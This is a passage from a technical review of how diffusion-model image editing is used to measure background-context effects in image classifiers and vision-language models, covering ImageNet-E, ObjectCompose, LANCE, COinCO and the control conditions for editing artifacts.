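The number *a*ₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step, when the photograph is nearly intact, to almost 0 at the last, when it is nearly all noise. Suppose *a*ₜ is 0.64, a pixel's value is 0.5 and the noise at that pixel is 1. The mixture is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network predicts that the noise was 0.9, the estimate of the original pixel is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8, or about 0.58.

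A diffusion model makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise gradually. Its first estimates are poor, so it removes only a little of the predicted noise at each step before predicting again. Many models also use a text description to guide the predictions.

Masked editing adds one operation to every step:

*x*ₜ₋₁ = *M* × (original object, with noise added) + (1 − *M*) ×

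Here *M* is 1 inside the object's mask and 0 outside it. *High-Resolution Image Editing via Multi-Stage Blended Diffusion* (2022) describes this rule, but with the mask marking the background. The object gets about as much noise as the background still has at that step, so the network can process the two as a single noisy image. As the noise decreases, the network can give the background some of the object's colours, continue the ground under its feet and perhaps add a shadow. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) links blending at each step to more harmonious results.

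Only the background can adapt, though, so a dog photographed at noon keeps its noon light whatever the network generates behind it. Errors in the mask also have new consequences. If the mask includes a strip of snow, the snow is restored at every step, and the network may well generate more snow to match. If the mask misses the dog's tail, the network may generate a new one.

Some editors, including Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed version of the picture. The compression loses detail, so the restored object doesn't exactly match the original and blends poorly at the border. The 2022 paper describes a fix that retunes the decompressing network for each picture. Newer editors often follow the same basic steps. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) describes pipelines that find a mask, smooth its edge and inpaint the rest, and one of them keeps the one of several versions that a CLIP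 model ranks highest. Choosing pictures this way could inflate CLIP's score in a later test.

### Simpler and busier backgrounds in ImageNet-E

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) used diffusion in *ImageNet-E* because they thought the obvious paste artifacts in ImageNet-9 cast doubt on its results. They edited 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals from 373 classes, each in 11 ways. They left out people, whom their diffusion model drew badly.

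Their background edits don't start from pure noise. They add 50 steps' worth of noise to the original photograph and then remove it, so much of the original layout survives. While removing it, they steer the background with a measure of complexity:

complexity = sum of the amplitudes in the picture's Fourier transform

A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine stripes, each with a strength called its amplitude. A picture of a thicket has more strong waves than one of a plain wall. At each step, the program estimates the finished picture, works out which small changes would raise or lower the sum of the amplitudes, and adjusts the background accordingly. A setting called λ controls the direction and strength of the adjustment, with −20 for simpler backgrounds and 20 for busier ones. Li and colleagues also tried counting only the fine waves, but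 that tended to produce noise instead of texture.

In one further condition, they gave the object a random background from ImageNet. In another, they replaced the complexity measure with a classifier's error, to steer the background toward whatever confused the classifier. For the control, they set λ to zero, which adds noise and removes it without steering. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

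| Model | Control | Simpler | Busier | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 7.30 | 13.35 | 13.34 | 29.92 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.69 | 3.75 | 4.86 | 6.04 | 16.49 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 4.88 | 11.56 | 15.28 | 20.09 | 36.14 |
| Average of seven standard models | 1.34 | 6.19 | 9.23 | 11.86 | 27.87 |

"Zero-shot" means that CLIP picks the label whose text best matches the picture, without training on ImageNet's labels. All these models are several years old, so the losses are mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons between conditions are still useful.

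With busier backgrounds, CLIP loses 15.28 points and ResNet-50 loses 13.35. After subtracting each model's loss in the control, ResNet-50 loses slightly more, 11.38 points against CLIP's 10.40. CLIP's larger total loss therefore comes from its greater sensitivity to the noising and denoising.

The results for simpler backgrounds are the most puzzling. Li and colleagues expected objects to be easier to see against plain surroundings, but all the models did worse than in the control. Simplifying the background may remove useful parts of the scene, such as the branches around a bird. Alternatively, steering the diffusion model may introduce artifacts, which would also explain some of the loss with busier backgrounds.

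Li and colleagues also changed the object's size and position. They removed the object by inpainting, resized or moved it, and blended it back in over 25 steps. Shrinking it to 5% of the picture lowered the seven standard models' scores by an average of 18.3 points. Shrinking it and placing it at random lowered them by 22.6, so the change in position added only about 4 points. Shrinking also removes detail from the object, so the 18.3-point drop isn't purely an effect of unexpected size. Enlarging the object as far as the frame allowed lowered scores by 2.2 points, which suggests that removing and blending do little harm by themselves. However, the larger object may have been easier to recognise, which would hide some of the harm.

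### Measuring how real the edited pictures look

To check that the edits stayed close to real photographs, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A network called Inception converts every picture in two collections into a list of features, and FID compares the average and spread of those features. With only one feature, it would be:

FID = (difference between the averages)² + (difference between the spreads)²

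If one collection had an average of 2 and a spread of 1 on a single feature, and the other had an average of 5 and a spread of 2, the FID would be (5 − 2)² + (2 − 1)² = 10. The full FID uses many features and also compares how they vary together. Identical collections score 0.

The ImageNet-E pictures with random backgrounds had an FID of 15.57 from ImageNet, compared with 34.99 for ImageNet-9. This is encouraging, but the difference may not be due only to cleaner seams, because the two collections also contain different classes and numbers of pictures, both of which affect FID. The 15.57 also doesn't cover the pictures with busier backgrounds. A low FID doesn't rule out a thin halo around the object, because the score summarises whole pictures.

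The resized objects give a fairer comparison because both methods were used for the same kind of edit. Pasting gave an FID of 50.64, and diffusion blending gave 32.59. Blending therefore brought these pictures considerably closer to ImageNet, though they remained much farther from it than one would expect from the FID of 15.57.

Networks such as ResNet-50 rescale their features using averages from the training photographs. Recomputing those averages on the test pictures usually raises accuracy when the pictures are blurred or noisy. As another check, Li and colleagues recomputed them on the pictures with busier backgrounds, and ResNet-50's accuracy went from 79.34% to 79.33%. The edits therefore don't seem to act like a general corruption of the picture, but a fault confined to the object's outline might hardly affect these averages.

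### What the noise-and-denoise control leaves out

A busier background isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one, which is one problem with reading ResNet-50's 13.35 points as about 2 points of artifact and 11 of context. A fish among denser coral is still in a suitable place, but its outline is harder to pick out. The extra texture can also resemble something else on the label list. ResNet-50 changed its answer for one picture from "night snake" to "spider web" when the background became more complex.

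Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on patterned backgrounds. It lost 27.6 points against a checkerboard, 29.8 against stripes and 35.5 against leopard fur, all at least twice its loss on random ImageNet backgrounds. Leopard fur is evidence for the label "leopard", but stripes and checkerboards don't suggest any habitat, so much of the harm from such backgrounds must come from the pattern rather than from an expectation about where animals live.

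The control also adds no new content. Without steering, the network mostly restores the original photograph, because the layout is still visible through the light noise. A steered edit has to generate new leaves, ripples or pebbles, and the network may draw them badly, join them awkwardly to the object or extend the object into them. The control need not have any of these faults, so the 1.97-point loss measures the effect of the noising and denoising, not of the whole edit.

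ImageNet-E's random backgrounds come closest to a mismatched composite, but the dataset has no set with random backgrounds from the object's own class. ResNet-50 lost 13.3 points on the random backgrounds, compared with 19.9 on ImageNet-9's objects pasted onto random backgrounds. The difference may be partly due to ImageNet-E's softer seams, but the different photographs and labels may also contribute.

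### Looking for a matched edit in ObjectCompose

*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) replaces the whole background according to a text prompt. One network finds the object's mask, and Stable Diffusion then fills everything outside it, starting from pure noise. Some prompts name only the object's class ("A picture of a" followed by the label). Others are captions that BLIP-2, a captioning model, generated for the original photograph. A third group specifies vivid colours, and a fourth specifies textures. For the adversarial backgrounds, the researchers start with the caption and repeatedly adjust the generator's internal representations to make ResNet-50 fail.

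Malik and colleagues ran no equivalent of ImageNet-E's noise-and-denoise control, but their class-label and caption prompts might serve as matched edits. Unlike that control, both require the diffusion model to generate new content. A good matched background should provide about as much information about the object as the original did, which can be checked using their tests with the object masked out.

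| Background | Seven ImageNet classifiers | Seven CLIP models | CLIP models, object masked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | 77.4% | 20.1% |
| Class label | 94.7% | 81.6% | 34.6% |
| Caption | 91.1% | 71.5% | 24.6% |
| Colour | 83.4% | 59.1% | 6.3% |
| Texture | 81.6% | 58.9% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial | 21.7% | 32.9% | not reported |

The class-label prompt fails the check. With the object hidden, CLIP still named it 34.6% of the time, far more often than from the original backgrounds. The prompt apparently leads the generator to add signs of the class to the background, perhaps including parts of another animal of that class. That would explain why CLIP did better on these edited pictures than on real photographs. Malik and colleagues suggest that the reason may be that the generator uses a CLIP text encoder, but DINOv2, which learned its features without text, also got better at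 naming the hidden object, with accuracy rising from 39.0% to 54.7%.

The caption prompt comes much closer. CLIP scored 24.6% from these backgrounds alone, against 20.1% from the originals, and DINOv2 scored 40.6% against 39.0%. Taking the caption pictures as the matched condition splits the classifiers' loss with colour backgrounds as follows:

97.71 − 83.37 = (97.71 − 91.08) + (91.08 − 83.37)

14.34 = 6.63 + 7.71

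Nearly half of the loss therefore occurs even when the new background suits the object. For texture, the second part is 9.53 points.

Some of the 6.63-point drop may come from how Malik and colleagues chose their photographs. They kept pictures that an ensemble of the same seven models had mostly classified correctly. Accuracy on the originals was therefore near 98%, and almost any disturbance would lower it. But the CLIP models, which weren't in the ensemble, lost a similar 5.94 points with the caption backgrounds, so selection can't be the whole explanation.

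The second part is probably too large for a different reason. Malik and colleagues tried four colour prompts and four texture prompts and put the worst of each in their main results. On their full set of 5,505 pictures, the classifiers averaged 92.1% with caption backgrounds, 87.2% across the colour prompts and 84.9% across the texture prompts. These averages give gaps of about 5 and 7 points, while the worst prompts, also on this set, give 7 and 12. With the mildest texture prompt, a plain request for textures in the background, the classifiers scored only 3 points lower than with the captions.

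Artifacts could also differ between the two kinds of edit. Malik and colleagues reran their segmentation network on the edited pictures and measured how well the new masks overlapped the old ones. The overlap was at least 0.8 in about 90% of the pictures with colour backgrounds but only 70% of those with caption backgrounds. The generator may have extended the object more often when it drew a natural scene, or objects may simply be easier to outline against plain colours. If the objects were more distorted in the caption pictures, the comparison would understate the harm from the colour backgrounds.

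Malik and colleagues reduced such extensions by choosing large objects and slightly enlarging the masks. However, the enlarged masks preserve a rim of the original background, as loose masks do in ordinary composites.

FID does little to separate the causes, because it doesn't reflect whatever made the colour backgrounds harder. The caption pictures scored 30.98 and the colour pictures 31.65, so they were about equally far from ImageNet, but classifiers were at least 7 points less accurate on the colour pictures.

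A colour or texture background may lower accuracy mainly by removing the scene. When Malik and colleagues masked the background of the original photographs, the seven classifiers averaged 84.35%, close to their 83.37% on colour and 81.55% on texture. Wang and Lu found a similar result on ImageNet-9.

CLIP-style models may also lose accuracy because of how their labels are worded. The accuracy of one EVA-CLIP model fell from 95.84% on the original pictures to 88.33% on versions with colour backgrounds. Adding labels that mentioned the background, such as "a photo of a fish in the vivid colorful background", raised it to 92.95%, recovering more than half of the loss without changing the pictures. The model had evidently recognised many of these objects, but the plain labels described the edited pictures less well.

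### How the split changes with the pictures and the task

Malik and colleagues also tested the ImageNet-E method on 1,000 of their own photographs. Busier backgrounds lowered the seven classifiers' accuracy by 2.5 points on average, and simpler ones by 2.2. ResNet-50 lost 3.1 points with busier backgrounds, compared with 13.35 in the original study. The new photographs contained large, clearly outlined objects that the models already recognised well, so the smaller drop fits the finding by Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman that context matters less for large objects. A single figure for "the effect of the background" therefore means little unless readers know which pictures it came from.

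On COCO photographs, classifiers lost only 1.5 points with backgrounds generated from captions, but 20.6 with the worst colour prompt and 23.2 with the worst texture prompt. Editing itself would therefore account for almost none of the larger losses.

Detectors gave nearly the opposite result on the same collection. DETR's average precision was 65 on the originals, 53 with caption backgrounds and 52 with either colour or texture backgrounds. About 12 points of the 13-point drop occurred even when Malik and colleagues replaced the background with a suitable one. Without the caption condition, someone might have attributed the whole drop to unfamiliar surroundings.

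But a caption background is a flawed control for a detector. A generated street may contain new, unlabeled cars, and a detector that finds them would lose points for false detections, whereas a plain red background contains nothing extra to detect. The additional objects could be lowering the caption score and hiding a real effect of the scene.

### Classifiers built from an image generator

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* used the ObjectCompose pictures to test the classifier that is built from an image generator and that did much worse without backgrounds. The classifier's error for each label measures how badly it removes added noise from the picture when given that label. The comparison model, OpenCLIP, has the same text encoder.

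| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.43% | 97.52% |
| Class label | 96.95% | 99.62% |
| Caption | 84.95% | 94.48% |
| Colour | 76.76% | 92.00% |
| Texture | 72.38% | 90.10% |

The diffusion classifier lost 14.7 points with colour backgrounds and 19.1 with texture. The paper's summary gives OpenCLIP's loss as about 2 points, but the scores in its table imply 5.5 and 7.4, which are still clearly smaller losses than the diffusion classifier's. Measured from the caption backgrounds instead, the diffusion classifier lost 8.2 and 12.6 points and OpenCLIP lost 2.5 and 4.4. Each condition had only 525 pictures from 20 classes, so one point is about five pictures.

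This classifier depends so heavily on the background because of its scoring rule. The background often takes up most of the picture and so contributes most of the error. The ratio of error on the object to error on the background was between 0.40 and 0.50 for original, class-label and caption backgrounds, and between 0.25 and 0.35 for colour and texture backgrounds. A background that is hard to reconstruct can therefore outweigh the evidence from the object, even if it gives no information about where the object belongs.

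This test is also partly circular, because the classifier, Stable Diffusion 2, belongs to the same family as the model that generated the backgrounds. Such a model should easily reconstruct a picture under a class label that was in the picture's prompt, which may be why the classifier did 5.5 points better on class-label backgrounds than on real photographs. OpenCLIP also improved, so leaked class information must be part of the reason. When the study repeated the texture test with Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different design, accuracy fell from 42.10% to 26.67%. The dependence on backgrounds is therefore not limited to Stable Diffusion 2, although Stable Diffusion 3 was a poor classifier to begin with.

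### Regenerating the object instead of the background

An experimenter can also keep the real scene and generate a new object inside it. Yang, Jordan and colleagues did this in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (CVPR 2026) to make COinCO, a collection of 97,722 pictures, each from a different COCO photograph. For each picture, they picked an object at random, masked a box slightly larger than the object, and had Stable Diffusion fill the box with an object from a randomly chosen COCO category. The box helps remove traces of the old object and puts the seam in the background instead of along the new object's outline.

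Three large vision-language models then classified each new object as in or out of context based on its location, its size and the objects around it, ignoring image quality. An object that didn't suit the scene in any one of these respects counted as out of context. The three models agreed on 73,929 pictures, of which 64,879 were out of context and 9,050 in context. On a sample of 1,000, their labels matched those of human annotators 95.1% of the time.

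This is a promising basis for a context test, because fitting and unfitting objects were inpainted the same way. But Yang and colleagues don't report how well models recognise the two groups, and their quality check would distort that comparison. They kept a picture only if a detector, YOLOv8x, found the new object within three attempts at inpainting it. For example, if a detector finds 80 of 100 fitting objects and 60 of 100 unfitting ones, keeping only the objects it found would raise its score to 100% on both groups and hide the 20-point difference. The check would also shrink the measured effect for other detectors that make similar mistakes. It also measures more than image quality, since YOLOv8x missed about a third of the objects that people judged successful.

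The quality of the new object may also depend on how well it fits the scene. Yang and colleagues found that stronger generators, such as Flux and Qwen Image, were worse at producing out-of-context objects, which is partly why they used Stable Diffusion. A generator learns from photographs of cows in fields, so it may draw a better cow in a field than in a bathroom. Objects that don't fit would then be harder to recognise because the generator drew them badly, and the two groups would differ in artifacts as well as context.

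A picture edited with a diffusion model can look seamless to people and still contain plenty of evidence of the edit. CAT-Net, a network that detects signs of tampering in JPEG compression, located the regenerated boxes with an average precision of 90.3 out of 100. This result doesn't show that such traces affect an ordinary classifier, which isn't trained to detect them.

Yang and colleagues checked whether models trained on COinCO had learned about context or about inpainting. They trained small models to judge whether an object's location, size and accompanying objects suited the scene, then tested them on 2,000 unedited COCO photographs. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 91.4% for location and from 52.6% to 83.2% for size, and fell slightly for accompanying objects. They take this as evidence of real contextual reasoning. But the correct answer for every photograph was that the object fits,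 so a model that had only become more likely to give that answer would also improve. Unedited photographs of real objects in odd places would be a better test.

Studies that do report recognition scores, such as the one by Merlo and colleagues, suggest that more recent models still have trouble with odd surroundings. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) used COCO photographs to test 18 vision-language models and two detectors on unexpected objects and on the absence of expected ones, and performance fell there too.

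## Artifacts that image editors add

A model may do worse on an edited picture for reasons unrelated to the new scene. The editor may have redrawn the whole picture slightly differently, altered the object, added things nobody requested or made the wrong change. Any of these faults can look like a context effect if the experimenter compares only accuracy before and after the edit.

### Redrawing the whole picture

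Some image editors, such as Stable Diffusion, use a pair of networks called an autoencoder to compress the picture before editing and decompress it afterwards. The whole picture passes through the autoencoder even if the edit covers only a small part. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that this also changes regions outside the area marked for editing, and that the autoencoder alone accounts for about 97% of the shift in those regions' mix of coarse and fine detail.

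Image editors also shift colours. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligned Stable Inpainting* that the shift grows each time an image goes through the autoencoder. Removing one object and adding another in separate edits may therefore shift colours more than a single edit would.

The effect on a classifier depends on what it has to recognise. *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) passed chest X-rays through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without editing them. A classifier's score for detecting lung lesions fell from 0.766 to 0.728, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features it computed from the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98, so nearly identical features don't guarantee the same answers. If few of the X-rays showed lesions, some of the fall may be due to chance.

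*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports a related experiment. The researchers redrew ImageNet photographs with one of three autoencoders, trained a classifier on the results and tested it on untouched photographs. Accuracy was 69.7% to 70.6%, compared with 73.0% after training on the originals. When the test pictures kept only their fine detail, accuracy was between 37% and 38%, compared with 51.6% after training on the originals. When they kept only coarse detail, the difference was less than 2 points. A context test usually does the reverse, testing a photograph-trained model on redrawn pictures, so these figures don't measure how much accuracy such a model would lose. They suggest that redrawing is most likely to matter when recognition depends on fine texture.

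### When the object changes along with the scene

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test on ordinary photographs, which found almost no harm from redrawing. Its program edits photographs by editing their captions. One model describes the photograph, and a language model changes one part of the description, such as the background, another object or an adjective. Stable Diffusion then redraws the photograph to match. For part of this process, it reuses attention maps from the original, which help preserve the layout, but no mask protects the object.

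As a control, Prabhu and colleagues had the program reconstruct the photographs without changing the captions.

| Model | Original | Reconstructed | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 79.86% | 74.01% |
| ViT-B | 85.42% | 85.42% | 79.00% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42% | 85.24% | 81.18% |
| CLIP | 56.25% | 55.90% | 48.27% |

Reconstruction lowered accuracy by at most 0.35 points, compared with 4 to 8 points for the edits. Prabhu and colleagues conclude that the image generation process didn't cause the loss.

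Malik and colleagues used the image editor LANCE to change the backgrounds of 1,000 of their own photographs. The accuracy of their seven ImageNet classifiers fell from 97.7% to 85.4%. When they masked the background in both the original and edited pictures, accuracy still fell, from 84.4% to 71.6%. The new scene can't explain that 12.8-point loss, because it was masked. LANCE must have changed the objects themselves or moved them partly out of the unmasked area.

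Accuracy fell about as much with the background hidden as with it visible, but this doesn't prove that the scene had no effect. An object is harder to recognise without its surroundings, so the same damage to it may reduce accuracy more when the background is hidden. The original LANCE study also used different photographs, from 15 classes for which models are known to rely heavily on context.

The reconstruction control probably missed this damage because reconstructing a photograph is much easier than editing it. The program tunes the process to reproduce the original, and the caption doesn't call for any changes. Prabhu and colleagues note that larger changes, such as a new background or different weather, work best when the program reuses the original's attention maps for a smaller share of the steps. The edits that change the scene most are therefore likely to protect the object least.

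Editors that use a mask can still change an object by extending it beyond the mask. *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes a way to measure this expansion and a modified generator that reduces it by a factor of 3.6 on average, compared with a leading alternative. Malik and colleagues found that expansion was especially a problem for small objects when the prompt named only the object's class. A prompt such as "a picture of a dog" applies to the whole canvas, so the generator may extend the dog into the area meant for the background.

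Their segmentation results give a rough idea of how often this happens. With class-label prompts, the object's new outline overlapped the old one by at least 0.8 in only 65% of pictures and by less than 0.2 in 8%. Some of these mismatches may be segmentation errors.

### Things the editor adds

A generator learns which things tend to appear together, and it may use those associations to fill a gap. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned inpainting because it might, for example, fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

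An added insect would be especially harmful in ImageNet-9, because "insect" is one of the nine answers. In a background-only test, a classifier could get the right answer by recognising the added insect, and the experimenter would attribute the success to the flower. If the experimenter pasted a dog onto the same background, the classifier might answer "insect" because the picture contained one. Both errors would exaggerate how much the scene matters. The tiled strips in ImageNet-9 avoid this problem but leave an obvious repeated pattern.

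Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest several reasons why inpainting models add unwanted objects. During training, the models often have to restore hidden objects that the caption doesn't mention, so they learn to add objects that the prompt doesn't mention. Clues outside the mask can also lead a model to redraw what the experimenter removed. If the experimenter masks a dog but not its shadow, the model may fill the gap with another dog.

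Under their definition, an object is unwanted only if neither the visible surroundings nor the instructions support it. An insect on a flower might not count, since flowers make insects likely. A method that removes every unsupported object could therefore still leave the additions that most distort a context test.

One way to measure the problem is to hide the original object and test what a model can still recognise. This test revealed the extra class information in Malik and colleagues' class-label backgrounds.

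### Edits that leave the wrong label

An edit can also make the original label wrong. One LANCE photograph of a typewriter had the label "space bar". Replacing the typewriter with a stapler also removed the space bar, so the test would count an error against a classifier that correctly stopped reporting a space bar.

Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 people to judge 50 edited pictures. On average, they found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases, and in 93% of cases where the edit had changed the background. Even a few wrong labels matter, because the losses in accuracy were small. Suppose that 5% of the labels were wrong and that ResNet-50 would have classified 80% of those pictures correctly before the edit. If it never gave the outdated label afterwards, these pictures alone would lower its accuracy by 4 points, most of its 5.8-point loss. With only 50 pictures, the true share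 of wrong labels could easily be higher or lower.

The same people rated how well each edit had carried out the requested change. Background edits got the lowest average, 3.3 out of 5, partly because the program sometimes altered the wrong region. They also affected the classifiers' confidence more than any other kind of edit did, and some of that effect may therefore come from changes to other parts of the image.

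### Controls for editing artifacts

No single control covers all these faults.

| Control | What it helps rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No-op edit | Harm from redrawing the picture | Faults that arise when the editor draws something new |
| Matched edit | Harm from drawing a new but typical scene | Artifacts that are worse in unusual scenes |
| Restoring the object's original pixels | Changes inside the object's outline | Seams around the object and growth beyond it |
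| Automatic check of the changed area | Large changes in the wrong place | Faint changes across the picture |
| Human screening | Failed edits and wrong labels | Traces that people can't see |
| Second editor | Peculiarities of one editor | Faults that both editors share |

### A no-op edit with a current editor

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a no-op control for Qwen-Image-Edit, in which the researchers asked the editor to preserve everything in a photograph. In the task, a vision-language model decides whether a photograph supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. For 500 pairs of photographs and sentences, the researchers compared the no-op edit with removing an object from the photograph. They tested one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the results.

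They measured how far each edit moved the probabilities the model assigned to the three answers:

shift = ½ × (sum of the absolute changes in probability)

For example, if the probabilities go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the shift is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2. The model either answered and then explained its answer, or reasoned in writing before answering.

| | No-op edit | Object removed |
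|---|---|---|
| Average shift, answer first | 0.0348 | 0.0960 |
| Average shift, reasoning first | 0.0787 | 0.1381 |
| Answers changed, answer first | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Answers changed, reasoning first | 8.0% | 13.8% |

When the model answered first, removing an object moved the probabilities by 0.0612 more than the no-op edit did (95% interval 0.0424 to 0.0807). When it reasoned first, the difference was 0.0595 (interval 0.0277 to 0.0919). Redrawing alone therefore doesn't explain the effect of removing an object.

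The no-op shift is still large enough to matter, at 36% of the shift from removing an object when the model answered first and 57% when it reasoned first. If the model's written reasoning varies from run to run, some of the no-op shift would occur even with an identical picture. Testing each unedited photograph twice would show how much.

Subtracting the no-op shift also doesn't isolate the effect of removing the object, because shifts are measured by size, not direction. If redrawing raises the probability of an answer by 0.03 and the object's absence lowers it by 0.10, the total shift is 0.07. Subtracting 0.03 gives 0.04, less than half the true effect. That effect also isn't always one of context, because the removed object was sometimes part of what the sentence described.

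### Why a matched edit is a stronger control

A no-op edit adds no new content, so it shares the weakness of ImageNet-E's noise-and-denoise control. A matched edit does add content, because the experimenter asks the same editor for a different scene of a kind in which the object normally appears. Comparing it with a mismatched edit, which requests an unusual scene, gives:

*A*(original) − *A*(mismatched) = [*A*(original) − *A*(no-op)] + [*A*(no-op) − *A*(matched)] + [*A*(matched) − *A*(mismatched)]

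The brackets give, in order, the loss from redrawing, the loss from drawing new content that suits the object, and the background gap for edited pictures. In an invented example, a model scores 95% on the originals, 94% after a no-op edit, 88% after a matched edit and 80% after a mismatched one. An experimenter with only the no-op control would attribute 14 points to the unusual scene, but comparing the mismatched edit with the matched one reduces that to 8 points.

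Losses in the middle bracket can be substantial. Malik and colleagues' caption backgrounds, which come close to a matched edit, lowered classifiers' accuracy by 6.6 points. LANCE's reconstructions can't measure this kind of loss.

A matched edit can still leave some artifacts unaccounted for, because generators may draw typical scenes better than unusual ones. Stronger generators had trouble with COinCO's out-of-context objects, which suggests that they do. If so, the last bracket would include some harm from poor drawing.

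*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a form of matched edit to test vision-language models on unusual pictures, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign or a three-legged peacock. The researchers also generated or regenerated the ordinary pictures with Google's Gemini, so that a model couldn't do better on them just because they were untouched photographs. Two people labelled each picture without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept it only if both chose that answer and found the quality acceptable.

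Their main experiment provides another check on editing damage. They gave the models 16 worked examples before the question and left the test pictures unchanged. Accuracy for the largest Qwen3-VL model rose by 27.2 points on the unusual pictures and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The unusual pictures must have contained enough evidence to correct many of the model's first answers. Artifacts might still have made that evidence harder to use, and most of the tasks concerned an object's own properties rather than its scene. But experimenters could use the same approach to check whether objects in unusual scenes are still recognisable.

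### Restoring the object's original pixels

If redrawing has altered the object, an experimenter can copy its original pixels back into the edited picture. This restores any lost detail, but the new surroundings keep the colour shift from the autoencoder, so a seam may appear around the object.

Wang, Yu and colleagues found such seams when they did the reverse, keeping the original surroundings and filling a hole with generated content. They propose scoring the seams by blurring the picture to remove fine texture, then measuring how much the remaining colour changes near the mask's edge differ from those in the original. Their tests also suggest that a better autoencoder wouldn't remove the seams completely, because the compressed content that the diffusion model generates differs from that of real photographs.

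Copying the object's original pixels back into the edited image does not remove any parts the generator has added to the object outside the mask, such as an extra leg on a dog. Experimenters who restore the object this way should do so for both matched and mismatched backgrounds and check whether the seams around it are equally strong in both.

### Checking where the picture changed

*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) automatically checks whether an edit changed only its target. A language model identifies the target from the instruction, and two vision models then find and outline it. For an added object, they search the edited picture, because the original doesn't contain it. The program widens the outline slightly, aligns the two pictures and marks every pixel where the colour, edges or local structure changed noticeably.

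An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it did. The program retries each failed edit once, and about 20% pass on the second try. Ding and colleagues exclude those that fail again.

The 30% limit is generous for a context test, since it lets nearly a third of the rest of the picture change. The Qwen-Image-Edit study used stricter rules for its main collection of edits. It rejected a picture if more than 20% of all pixels changed, or if less than half of the changed area lay on the object the editor was supposed to remove.

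Suppose the target covers 5% of a picture, and an edit changes all of it along with 20% of everything else. Ding and colleagues' limits would allow this edit, because 20% is below 30%. But about 24% of the whole picture has changed, and only about a fifth of the changed area is on the target, so the edit would fail both of the Qwen study's rules.

To test background edits, an experimenter would reverse the check and require the object to stay almost unchanged. LANCE's automatic check instead uses CLIP to judge whether the picture changed in the way the caption did, so an edit can pass even if it damages the object.

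Strict checks can also hide part of a context effect by selecting the easier pictures, as COinCO's detector check could. In the Qwen study, only 35.5% of candidates from one photograph collection and 41.1% from another passed all the filters.

People still find faults in edits that pass. In a manual check of 141 examples from the Qwen study, the edit and its description were correct in 87.9%. In a separate check of 60 pairs, three people working independently judged that the editor had removed the right object in 93.3% of cases and that the task still made sense in 86.1%.

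### Repeating the test with a second editor

Ding and colleagues also repeated part of their benchmark with a different editor. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how often a vision-language model's answer and explanation both fit the edited picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.61 on edits by Gemini 3 Pro Image and 0.60 on edits by FLUX.2 Max. For those scores, a Qwen model chose what to edit and judged the answers. When GPT-5.2 did both instead, the scores were 0.53 and 0.54.

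Changing the editor therefore made much less difference than changing the judge. A second scoring method, which graded answers on a scale, gave a larger difference between editors with the Qwen judge (0.65 and 0.60) but not with GPT-5.2 (0.57 and 0.56). The 95% intervals were roughly 0.1 wide, so the test could easily have missed a small difference. Since the results for the two editors were so close, a peculiarity of one editor is unlikely to have caused most of the failures. However, both were trained on large collections of pictures and may have trouble with the same unusual scenes.

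## Tests without pasting: rendered scenes and ordinary photographs

Some researchers avoid editing photographs. They either render the object and its surroundings together in a 3D program or look for ordinary photographs in which an object happens to be somewhere unusual. Neither kind of picture has a seam around the object, but both can differ from typical photographs in other ways.

### Household scenes in a simulator

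For *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter and colleagues used VirtualHome, a 3D simulator of furnished apartments, because of the faults they saw in pasted images. With it they made more than 15,000 pictures of household objects from 36 categories.

They broke three rules separately. They violated gravity by leaving objects hanging in the air, co-occurrence by putting objects where they don't belong, and relative size by enlarging objects in normal scenes two, three or four times. Another 910 pictures violate both gravity and co-occurrence, and 2,309 show an object on speckled grey instead of in a scene.

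Rendered pictures have their own unfamiliar look. A model trained on photographs may do badly on a rendered mug wherever it stands, because the surfaces are too smooth or the light too simple. The normal rendered scenes control for this, as matched composites do for pasting:

context effect ≈ *A*(normal rendered scene) − *A*(rendered scene with a violation)

The rendered look lowers both scores, so its effect on the difference between them should mostly cancel out. It won't cancel completely if a rendered plum with little surface detail makes the model depend more on the scene, as a badly cut object does.

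*Context-Robust Object Recognition via Object Manipulations in a Synthetic 3D Environment* (Karev, 2021), a thesis by a co-author of *When Pigs Fly*, covers the same experiments and describes problems with the pictures. Bugs in the simulator made some pictures too dark, and in others the camera was outside the room or something hid the object. A program removed those, but it couldn't judge when a partly hidden object was too hidden. VirtualHome also doesn't detect collisions, so enlarged or floating objects sometimes ran into their neighbours. The researchers removed pictures with either problem by hand, in some cases going through more than 10,000. Collisions occurred only in the size and gravity conditions, so any that the researchers missed would make those violations look more harmful to recognition than they are.

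### What people could name at a glance

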